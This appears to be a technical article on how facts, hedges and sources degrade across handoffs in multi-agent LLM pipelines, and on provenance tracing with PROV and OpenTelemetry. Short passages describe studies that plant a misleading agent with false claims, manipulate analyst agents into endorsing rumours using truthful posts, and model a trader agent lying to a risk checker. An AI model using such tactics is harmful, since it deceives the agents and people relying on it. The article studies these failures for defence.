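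### Three rounds of discussion

Facts disappear fastest when agents discuss an issue and form opinions. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked this with DelibTrace, a test that uses 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each background into short facts, about 12 per dilemma and 16 per story, and marked about half or more as critical, meaning that leaving one out could change how someone judges the issue.

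Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, and wrote a post that was supposed to mention all its facts. The agents then read each other's posts and revised their own over three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 identified which facts the posts still contained. The table shows the share of critical facts that remained in at least one agent's post after the final round, for runs in which every agent could read all the others' posts.

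| Model | Moral dilemmas | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 71.5% |

When GPT-4.1 agents in a tree-shaped network could read only what their neighbours wrote, they lost 72% of the critical facts in the news stories. Differences in style may explain part of the gap between models. When asked to briefly describe what 100 other news articles were about, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

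Wan and colleagues also report scores for individual agents, which fell by 60 to 85 points, but these exaggerate the loss. Each score is the number of original facts an agent kept, divided by the number of facts it either started with or now mentions. An agent that kept all five of its own facts and adopted five from the others would score 50%. The shares in the table do not have this problem, because they cover the whole group.

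Rewriting alone explains less than a third of the loss. In a control run, GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts three times without seeing other agents' posts. Their retention of the critical facts in the news stories fell by 19.2 points, compared with 67.8 points in the full discussion.

The facts that survived were more general than the ones that disappeared. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader in 58% of the news stories and 65% of the dilemmas, up from 34% and 31% after the first round. An explanation based on these facts could therefore mislead a reader even if every sentence in it were true. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 both chose the facts and judged the result, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical.

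Wan and colleagues also planted a false claim with one agent. The group could have caught this error, unlike the false name in the relay, because the other agents' facts came from the true article. GPT-4.1 recognised every false claim when given the full article, but in discussion the false claim still appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs.

### Copying everything and choosing what to say

One capable model kept 97% of its facts through six handoffs while another kept 32% through three rounds, probably mainly because the agents had different jobs. Zeng told each agent to reissue the complete brief. In DelibTrace, an agent had to give its view in one coherent paragraph and keep its facts and details as far as possible, but anyone who argues a case in a paragraph leaves most of the details out.

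Zeng explains the conflict with earlier work in the same way. In one earlier pipeline, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, but Zeng notes that those stages had to transform their material, whereas the relay only had to preserve it. The run with the extra analysis supports this explanation, since its agents did more work but still had to reissue everything, and they lost almost nothing.

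Nobody has yet given the same model the same facts under both instructions, so the explanation is likely but not proven. It still suggests an easy precaution, which is to let the analyst write any conclusion but have it also copy a short list of facts, including both dates, word for word.

An agent may also still know a fact that it does not repeat. All four studies that planted facts looked mainly at what agents wrote, so they would count a fact as lost if an agent knew it but considered it too obvious to mention. Whether the fact is gone depends on what the agent can still see. In DelibTrace, the prompt for each new round contained only the agent's last post and the posts it had received from others. Once a fact was missing from all of these, the agent could not recover it, as the data-processing inequality implies. The same omission does less harm in a system that keeps the original documents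 available.

A tester can find out whether an agent left a fact out of its message or doesn't have it by checking the message and then questioning the agent. If the analyst left out the expiry date but can give it when asked, better instructions for its message should be enough. If it can't give the date, someone has to go back to the certificate.

### Right answers from wrong records

The most common way to test a system is to check its answers, but this can miss serious damage to the facts behind them. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured answers and the underlying facts separately with OffQuery, a benchmark of 1,310 medical cases and 93 disaster-response cases. Each case starts with a reliable record. Part of the record goes into notes that all the agents share, and the rest is divided among the agents, usually five to eight of them. The test then gives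 one agent a false account and adds false facts to the shared notes, both supporting the same wrong answer.

Across seven models and three sets of cases, the systems answered 64.7% of the questions correctly. When they had to reconstruct the shared facts, they scored only 43.1% on a measure that rewards keeping true facts and leaving out false ones. The complete reliable record scores about 88% on this measure, so the systems achieved roughly half of what was possible. They identified the agent with the false account 14.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

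Even when the record was fully reliable, the score for the shared facts fell from 88% to 58% when Wan and colleagues divided it among GPT-4o agents in one set of medical cases. Accuracy on the questions fell only from 94% to 88%, so checking only the answers would have revealed little of this loss.

A system can get the right answer from a partly wrong record because answering most questions requires only part of the record. Suppose the logistics agent reports the correct production date but the wrong warehouse, and both go into the shared notes. The analyst decides whether to reject the batch by comparing the two dates. Its verdict is correct, and so is an explanation that cites the dates. No module has a reason to check the warehouse to answer this question, so the error stays in the notes. A week later, another agent reads the notes and sends a lorry to the wrong warehouse to collect the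 batch.

Wan and colleagues call this an off-query failure. Part of their evidence for how it works is that false facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations that models gave for wrong answers, but in only 14% to 19% of those for right answers. The difference is suggestive, but the explanations are the models' own reports, and a model may use a fact it does not mention.

Stronger evidence comes from a test of 100 medical cases in which the system had answered correctly although false information remained in its record. A model then wrote a full clinical plan from each record, and in 43% of the cases the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between two plans, but the system had answered the narrower question correctly from the same record in every case.

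The explanation of the current answer can be complete despite an off-query failure, so such a failure does not by itself create an inference gap. But it means a correct answer is weak evidence that the facts behind that answer survived. A planted-fact test should therefore include facts that the current question does not need.

### Checking facts before sharing them

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose ReGround, which checks the evidence before the agents rely on it. It first hides the shared notes, which may be wrong, and looks for two agents whose accounts conflict. The other agents give evidence for or against each account, and the agent with less support becomes a suspect. After repeating this several times, the system compares each suspect's account with evidence from agents not under suspicion and identifies the misleading agent.

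ReGround then splits the shared notes into single facts and checks each against the trusted agents. It keeps the facts they support, removes the rest, adds those agents' own information, and answers the question from the result. This improved all three scores for every model on every set of cases.

| Average over seven models and three sets of cases | Ordinary collaboration | ReGround |
|---|---|---|
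| Identifying the agent with the false account | 14.3% | 58.1% |
| Reconstructing the shared facts | 43.1% | 73.8% |
| Answering the question | 64.7% | 73.6% |

In relative terms, Wan and colleagues report that these gains average 309.0%, 82.9% and 17.6% across the same combinations. The first figure is so large partly because the starting point was low.

The main test also suits ReGround, because exactly one agent is misleading and the procedure looks for exactly one. ReGround raised performance from 45.2% to 60.8% when several agents had false information, and from 26.4% to 49.7% when the false information was spread across agents, but many errors remained in both cases.

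Removing unsupported facts can also remove true ones, because a true fact that only one source can confirm looks much like a false one that no source supports. If the expiry date were in the shared notes and the records agent were wrongly suspected, ReGround could delete that date, even though the verdict depends on it. The company could reduce this risk by letting the system reopen the certificate file before it deletes anything.

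### Testing a system of one's own

None of these studies included the strongest models available in December 2026. The four models in AgentCollabBench were small or low-cost, and Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024. In DelibTrace, an April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 lost the most, and the newer Gemini and Qwen models lost far less. The models in OffQuery range from GPT-4o (2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Zeng used DeepSeek-v4-flash in June 2026.

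Newer models will probably lose fewer facts, but they can give more accurate answers without improving in every other way. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5 was right 86% of the time and GPT-4o 67% on the medical cases where the shared notes originally held enough to answer the question. But GPT-5 identified the misleading agent in only 11% of cases, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

A company therefore learns more from planting facts in its own pipeline than from relying on these percentages. It can test its own models, prompts and network, and repeat the test whenever one of them changes. It should also measure more than the survival scores used here, which count facts one at a time and ignore whether a fact arrives with its source and degree of certainty. In the certificate pipeline, the tester could plant an expiry date and a production date, check that both reach the writer, and then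 prompt it to explain why they matter together. If the writer repeats both dates but cannot explain that the certificate lapsed before production, the link between them has been lost.

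## Passing on a fact with its source and uncertainty

Suppose the scan of the supplier's certificate is smudged, and the records agent reports that the certificate "appears to have expired on 3 March". The analyst repeats this to the writer as "expired on 3 March". A planted-fact test would count the date as successfully passed on, but the quality manager would reject the batch without knowing that the date was uncertain. Agents can also drop a fact's source or the history of how it changed during the run.

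### Summaries that sound surer than their sources

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models broaden the findings they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The source texts were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles, and most of the summaries were of abstracts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things instead of the ones studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

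For example, one abstract reported that in young people with type 2 diabetes, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks at two specified weekly doses. A summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. Among their summaries, 46 to 87 did for DeepSeek, 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and 76 to 93 for Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the prompt. After subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already general, these three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models stayed closest to the originals, exceeding them by at most 20 points. Several models also summarised the full articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in those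 summaries as in the ones experts had written for a medical digest.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. These counts include some harmless changes, since stating a finding in the present tense may be justified. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard and did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The same standard is right for a handoff, because the next module can't judge a claim properly if the previous one has already broadened it.

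In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change the certainty of a sentence when they rewrite it. Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain without knowing which was the original. Depending on the model and task, the rewrite changed the certainty in 12.5% to 75.3% of cases. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. People disagree a good deal about such comparisons, but GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human opinion better than a typical annotator did.

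In a chain of modules, a claim can sound surer with each rewrite. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly rewrote sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded surer than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. Belem and colleagues point out that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word as the scientific ones, so later rewrites had more left to remove, but they did not establish the cause of the difference.

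In the test closest to a real handoff, *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for the clinician taking over a patient's care. A program had marked 9,184 places where a document indicated how certain a finding was, as in "possible pneumonia". The summaries mentioned 50% to 55% of these findings. Of the findings they mentioned, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 42% became definite statements.

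Multiplying the two shares shows that fewer than a quarter of the findings reached the next clinician with their certainty intact. A summary has to leave things out, so not every missing finding is a mistake. But a clinician who reads "pneumonia" cannot tell that the original wording was "possible pneumonia". The figures are approximate, because two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of the program's markings correct. The scores also cover more than hedges, since about a third of the markings were firm negatives such as "no evidence of pneumonia".

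Better instructions help only partly. When Du and colleagues told the models to preserve hedged statements, the share of mentioned findings that kept their level of certainty rose to between 56% and 63%. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, and the share of newspaper-style rewrites with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. With these instructions, the models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it.

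Larger models were not consistently better either. Claude Opus 4.7 altered certainty in 56% of the newspaper rewrites, compared with 75% for the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. The evidence is also mixed on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At a temperature of 0, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer generalised conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

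More generally, Hu points out in *Silence Is Endorsement* that a handoff can keep a claim but drop the label marking it as unverified.

### Agreement between agents that share a source

Losing the source of a fact can cause a different error, where the next module counts one piece of evidence several times. Suppose the records agent and the archive agent both read the date 3 March from the same smudged scan and send it to the analyst. If there is a 10% chance that the smudge made both agents misread the date, it still has a 10% chance of being wrong after two reports. If the archive agent had instead used the issuer's register, with an independent 10% error rate, the chance of both being wrong would be only 1%. The analyst can't tell which case applies if both messages contain only "expired on 3 March".

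Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, studied what happens when several agents read the same material. They tested 14 language models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. For each rumour, five separate runs of a model acted as analysts and read the same social media feed of truthful posts, arranged to suggest the rumour though no single post established it. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared near reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the analysts concluded that there were 13 hostages.

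Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Hu and colleagues then tried two ways of catching the errors. A majority vote among the five analysts still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that could read the original feed and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

A vote removes errors only if the voters make different ones. These five analysts had the same posts and the same underlying model, so they tended to supply the same missing link. The judge's result is more worrying because the judge had the source. It also had five reports that argued for a conclusion, often confidently, which may have made the link seem established. The rates come from feeds designed to mislead, so ordinary reporting would probably produce fewer such errors. But an agent that counts five reports as five pieces of evidence would make the same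 mistake with an ordinary feed.

A simple formula shows how quickly a shared source makes agents err together. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), Li, Tao and colleagues treat each agent's error as a mixture of two parts. One part, with weight *ρ*, comes from evidence that all the agents read, and the other, with weight 1 − *ρ*, comes from evidence that only this agent read. If both parts vary equally and the private parts are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is

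*ρ*² / (*ρ*² + (1 − *ρ*)²).

When the agents share everything, the correlation is 1, and averaging their answers removes no error. The correlation is 0.5 at *ρ* = 0.5 and 0.94 at *ρ* = 0.8, so a little private evidence still leaves two agents far from independent. Real agents are probably more alike than the formula implies, because they often run on the same model.

### The lost history in the 2018 Uber crash

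On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software did not predict her path correctly, partly because one step discarded what an earlier step had recorded.

The software classified each object and then predicted where it would go, normally using the object's type and earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

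| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
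| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid sudden reactions to false alarms. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Each prediction made some sense by itself. At 2.6 seconds, the prediction step had only one known position for a new bicycle, which isn't enough to give a speed or direction. An explanation of that step would therefore show little wrong with it. The earlier positions would have shown an object moving across the road towards the car's lane, but the software no longer used them.

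Keeping the history would not have solved every problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, and it still predicted that the object would follow the lane, its usual prediction for vehicles and bicycles. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator was also looking down for most of the last six seconds and had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to remove the second operator from test cars.

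Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version and reported that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That version also contained other changes, including to emergency braking, so the replay does not show how much difference keeping the earlier positions made.

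A language-model pipeline has a similar weakness if each message contains only the latest value. If the records agent first reads the expiry date as 3 April and then changes it to 3 March, the analyst receives a date that seems as reliable as any other. The analyst doesn't see the change, which is the best clue that someone should check the certificate again.

### Sending the cited document with the conclusion

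One remedy is to send the evidence along with whatever a module concluded from it. Li and colleagues built this into a forecasting system and call it evidence pooling. Three agents estimate the probability of an event, such as the outcome of an election. The system works in four steps:

1. A search program ranks the documents by relevance. All three agents receive the top half, and the program deals out the rest so that each agent has some documents the others lack.
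2. Each agent writes a forecast and an argument that cites documents for its claims.
3. The other agents receive the argument and the full text of every document it cites, but they do not see the probability.
4. The agents forecast again, and the system averages the results and corrects for overconfidence.

Li and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The system beat the strongest of nine other methods by 13.2% on 250 questions from a prediction market and by 17.6% on 231 questions from another collection. Without the correction for overconfidence, the gain was about 9% on both.

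It is less clear how much of this came from sending the documents. The table shows the scores on the prediction-market questions before the final correction.

| What the agents read and exchange | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Some private documents; exchange arguments and cited documents | 0.1647 |
| Some private documents; exchange only numbers | 0.1687 |
| Some private documents; no exchange | 0.1698 |
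| All documents; exchange arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 |

Only the last version, in which all the agents read the same documents and saw each other's probabilities, was significantly worse than the first. Replacing the arguments and documents with bare numbers worsened the score so little that the difference could be chance. Hiding the probabilities in the last version improved its score to 0.1649, although on the other collection the agents with private documents still did better. The experiment therefore supports giving agents different evidence, and perhaps hiding their probabilities from each other, more strongly than it supports pooling evidence.

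The case for pooling is stronger when someone has to explain the answer. A module that receives only "70%" cannot tell which document the number is based on, while one that receives the argument and its documents can quote and check them. The pooling system also read about 20% fewer input tokens than the debate in the last row, because each agent started with only part of the material. In the certificate pipeline, the analyst would attach the certificate and the production log to its conclusion, so the writer could see the smudge. If the documents are too long to attach, the analyst could send the cited passages.

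### Answering from the source text alone

The final module could also work only from what the earlier modules read, without using their conclusions. Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, tested this on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. An agent chooses which paragraphs to read and keeps two lists, one of information it still needs and one of conclusions it has reached. Each conclusion has a status and cites the sentences that support it. A program stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads, which the agent can cite but not alter. When the reading ends, a fresh call to the same model receives the question and the stored sentences, but not the lists or the agent's intended answer.

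In one example, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It read that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but still settled on a wrong answer. The fresh call received the same sentences without the mistaken reasoning and returned the correct answer, Mary.

Diehl and Lim compared their method with three others on 1,000 questions from each of three collections, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini. They scored answers by word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

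| Compared with | Gain in answer score | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that reads and then answers | 8.3 to 32.8 points | One fewer call for the same reading |
| Agentic SSR, which checks each step before taking it | 10.6 to 29.1 points | 35.29 |
| Reflexion, which retries after a failed attempt | 1.1 to 15.9 points | 12.41 |

Evidence-Inference Reconstruction used 4.85 calls per question. Reflexion had an advantage in the comparison, because an outside program used the correct answer to determine when Reflexion stopped retrying. The simple agent was at a disadvantage because it had to fit its reading and its answer into six turns, while the new method had six turns for reading and a separate call for the answer. Some of the gain over the simple agent may therefore come from reading more.

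The method can't supply evidence that the agent never read. If no module in the certificate pipeline searched for a renewal, a fresh call with the certificate and the production log would miss it too. The final call must also fit all the source text, which was easy with a few paragraphs but would be harder with hundreds of long documents.

The main advantage for explanations is that one module sees both dates and draws the conclusion, so the inference no longer crosses a handoff. But this works only if the company acts on the final module's answer. If the analyst has already rejected the batch and the writer then reasons afresh from the documents, the writer produces a second opinion, which may be good but does not explain why the analyst rejected the batch.

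### A message with four fields

When the analyst does make the decision, its message has to contain its reasons in a form the next module can use and check. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) studied such messages with two agents built on GPT-4.1. A trader proposes a trade, and a risk manager approves or rejects it. The trader can attach a short text and a set of claims in fixed fields, such as the purpose of the trade and whether its risk is within the limit. The risk manager checks some of the fields.

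Bańka and Chudziak focused mainly on trades that came close to a limit but complied with it. Approval of these trades fell sharply when the trader sent no claims in fixed fields and recovered when it did. Approval of bad trades stayed low in both cases. This is partly because the experiment's rules told the risk manager to reject unclear proposals it could not check. The experiment also penalized longer text and each audit.

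Their model shows why the receiver need not check everything, even if the sender has a reason to lie. Suppose the sender gains *V* if a false claim succeeds and loses *L* if the receiver detects it. If true and false messages take equal effort to write, the sender can expect no gain from lying once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain, that chance is one in five. The records agent in the certificate example has no reason to lie, but fixed fields would still let the analyst check one date without rereading the whole file.

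For the certificate pipeline, the useful fields are the claim, its source, its status and the inference made. In the original version, the analyst sends the writer one sentence: "The supplier made the batch without a valid certificate." With the four fields and a smudged scan, its message would look like this:

| | Claim | Source | Status | Inference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The certificate expired on 3 March | Certificate file, expiry field | Read from a smudged scan; unconfirmed by the issuer | None |
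| B | The supplier made the batch on 9 March | Production log, date entry | Supplier's own record | None |
| D | This certificate covers this batch | None | Assumed | None |
| E | Nobody renewed the certificate before 9 March | None | Assumed; no module looked | None |
| C | The supplier made the batch without a valid certificate | A, B, D and E | Unconfirmed, because A, D and E are | 3 March comes before 9 March, so the certificate had lapsed unless someone renewed it |

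The last row matters most to the quality manager. C depends on all four other claims, so it can be no more certain than the weakest of them. The one-sentence version gave the writer no reason to suspect that C depended on two assumptions and a smudge. With the table, the writer can report the two dates and add that nobody has looked for a renewal.

A program should fill in the source field wherever it can, using the files the agent opened, because a model may cite a source it did not use. The field also protects against double counting. If the archive agent's message lists the same certificate file, the analyst can count both messages as one source for the date.

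The status field works best with a few labels that describe what someone did, such as "read", "reported", "confirmed" or "assumed". Degrees of probability are harder to distinguish. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right level out of five 78% of the time, but it did worst on "probable" and "possible". The model often dropped hedges when summarising but recognised most of them when asked about them, which gives some reason to expect a separate field to help. If the source contains a hedge, the agent should copy the exact words.

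Claims that change during a run need a fifth field for earlier values. For the expiry date, this field might contain "first read as 3 April". The Uber software had equivalent information but stopped using it when it would have been most useful.

The new message has about 100 words instead of nine, and the difference grows with every claim. The relay experiment showed that a capable model can copy labelled lines accurately when told to, but a later module with a different task may still condense them. None of these studies tested a message with all four fields, so the company should put a test claim with a hedge and a source into its own pipeline and check whether both reach the writer. It can keep messages shorter by writing out the fields only for claims that the conclusion needs.

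## Recording what each module saw and did

Even a message with all four fields is the analyst's own account of its work. If the quality manager doubts the verdict a month later, an engineer will need a trace of what the analyst received to check that account.

### Why a log of outputs is not enough

Suppose the company logs only what each module produces. The log for the rejected batch has four lines: "expired on 3 March", "made on 9 March", "made without a valid certificate" and "Reject: compliance risk". It looks complete, but at least three different runs could have produced it:

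- The analyst received both dates and compared them.
- The records agent's message arrived too late. The analyst instead used a note in its memory about the supplier's previous certificate, which had expired a year earlier.
- A software fault cut the expiry date from the analyst's input, and its instructions told it to treat a missing date as a missing certificate.

The first run is the only one in which the analyst reached its conclusion from the two dates in the log. The engineer can tell the runs apart by reading the analyst's full input, which is everything the model received when it drew the conclusion, including its instructions, other agents' messages and notes from memory. Full inputs also make it easier to find which module caused an error.

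| What the trace should hold | In the certificate run | What the engineer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Each module's full input | The analyst's instructions and both messages, word for word | Whether the analyst had both dates |
| Each module's output | The conclusion as the analyst sent it | Whether the writer received the same text |
| Tool calls and their results | The text that the file reader returned | Whether "3 March" came from the certificate |
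| Memory reads and writes | The note about the previous certificate | Whether a fact came from an earlier run |
| Versions of models, prompts, tools and documents | The certificate file as it was that day | Whether a rerun would use the same parts |
| An identifier that travels with the request | One run number on every entry | Which entries belong to this batch |

Each module has to copy the identifier into every call it makes. If the company checks hundreds of batches at once and one module drops the identifier, the engineer has to match that module's entries to batches by their times and contents. Numbering each message also helps, because the analyst's input then shows whether the date came from the records agent or the archive agent.

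### The certificate run in W3C PROV

The W3C's PROV data model gives these records a common structure with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, so in PROV the word also covers people and organisations.

Relations connect the three types. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an entity "was derived from" an earlier one that affected it. The table encodes the certificate run, including the batch's weight, which the analyst received and ignored.

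| Activity | Agent | Used | Generated | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the certificate | Records agent | Certificate file | A: expired on 3 March | A was derived from the certificate file |
| Reading the log | Logistics agent | Production log | B: made on 9 March; W: the weight | B and W were derived from the production log |
| Assessing the batch | Analyst | A, B and W | C: made without a valid certificate | C was derived from A and from B |
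| Writing the verdict | Writer | C | "Reject: compliance risk" | The verdict was derived from C |

The relations point backwards in time, so a program can start at the verdict and follow them to both files.

The analyst's row shows why "was derived from" is a separate relation. In PROV, an activity can use one entity, such as the weight here, and generate another that was not derived from it. Software can record use and generation automatically as messages arrive and leave, but recording a derivation requires a judgement about what affected what. Even a correct derivation doesn't include the reason that A and B together imply C. Capturing that reason requires a record of the links between claims.

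### PROV-AGENT and a metal 3D printer

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, and each tool call and model call as an activity. A model call uses a prompt, generates a response, and links to a description of the model, including its name, provider and settings. The PROV relation "was informed by" connects a tool call to the model calls it relied on. Ordinary computing steps go into the same graph, so a reader can follow a number from a sensor through a prompt into a later calculation.

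To capture all this, a programmer adds one line of code above each tool and puts a wrapper around the language model. The software then saves inputs, outputs, prompts and responses as the system runs. Anything without the added line or wrapper is missing from the graph unless another part of the software records it. For each agent, the first version saves only a name and identifier, although the data model can also store the versions of tools and models.

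Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on a process that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing to control a metal 3D printer. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer. A physics model on a high-performance computer simulates the options for the next layers, and another program scores them. An agent then prompts GPT-4o, running in the cloud, to choose an option. Each choice becomes part of the input for the next layer, so one mistake can spread through a print with thousands of layers.

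The graph can answer five kinds of question:

1. What did a decision depend on, all the way back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide at a given layer, which scores did it have, and what reasons did the model give?
3. Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later steps?
5. Where did wrong data come from, and how far did it spread?

The demonstration shows that one graph can connect work at the printer, on the high-performance computer and in the cloud. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the example queries ran on an imitation of the process. Souza and colleagues did not measure how often someone using the queries found the true cause of an error, or how much the recording slowed the system.

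A backward search also returns everything that came before a bad decision, without identifying the part that was wrong. Since each layer's decision uses the previous one, the full history of layer 500 includes 499 earlier decisions. A forward search may be more useful to the company checking certificates. If the company discovers that the records agent misreads dates on smudged scans, it can list every verdict that used one of those dates.

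### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

A company may be able to collect much of this with monitoring software it already has. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for traces. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with its start, its end and named fields. The project is now standardizing the names of fields that describe AI models and agents, so that products from different companies record the same thing in the same way.

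OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to, its data source and the model that responded. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post from a company that sells AI infrastructure, the conventions also cover planning, tool calls, whole workflows and memory operations. The conventions can record most of what the engineer needs.

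They aren't final, however. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) notes that they were still labelled "Development" on 4 December, so field names can change. Companies are adopting them anyway. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export for its Claude models and agents in October, as a public beta. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reported that connecting each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time, and the project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work.

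The default settings are a bigger problem for explanations, because they leave out the content of messages. A default trace of the certificate run could show that the analyst ran after the other two agents, which model it used and how many tokens it read, but it would contain neither date. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access controls as reasons for this default. Developers can put the content directly into the spans, which the document describes as best where volumes are manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in testing. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span.

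Full inputs take up a lot of storage because an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every call. If it makes 20 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the inputs total 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens, although the conversation is only 20,000 tokens long. Storing each message once and listing which messages each call received avoids most of this repetition.

The privacy risk of recording content depends on the task. A certificate for goods may contain little personal data, but the full input to a credit assessment is mostly information about the applicant. Holloran warns that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Wang advises companies to decide, before they start recording, who can read the content and how long to keep it. If a company deletes content after 30 days, an engineer who investigates later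 may find only the spans.

### Recovering dependencies from an ordinary log

Many systems already produce a log that lists tool calls in the order they happened, without showing which call depended on which. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that turns such a log into a graph similar to PROV's. It needs the arguments and response of each call, and works in four steps:

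1. It collects identifying strings from each response, such as file names, web addresses and storage numbers.
2. If the arguments of a later call contain one of these strings, it draws a link from the earlier item to that call.
3. It looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as a shared value, search term or column name, and saves them as candidates.
4. A language model receives the draft graph and the candidates and suggests changes. A program rejects any suggestion that refers to a missing item, runs backwards in time or breaks the structure of the graph.

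The graph keeps the three kinds of link separate, so a reader can see whether a link comes from an exact match, a weaker resemblance or the model's suggestion.

In one example, an agent calculated a frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log listed the agent's calls one after another. The graph showed that several quantities were used to calculate an intermediate constant, that two energy calculations used this constant, and that the frequency was calculated from both energies. A reader could use the graph to check that the frequency depended on the earlier results.

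Wu and colleagues say a full evaluation of their method is still under way. They have marked the true dependencies in ten logs by hand, 234 links in all, and call the first results promising, but they give no accuracy figures. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on very long logs or large collections of logs.

The certificate example suggests where text matching would struggle. If the records agent's response contains a file number and a later call opens that file, the match is exact. But if both the records agent and the archive agent reported "3 March", the text cannot show which copy the analyst used. An unrelated invoice from 3 March would also match. If the analyst wrote only "the certificate lapsed six days before production", there would be no date to match. Recording message numbers during the run would resolve most of these cases.

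### When only the text survives

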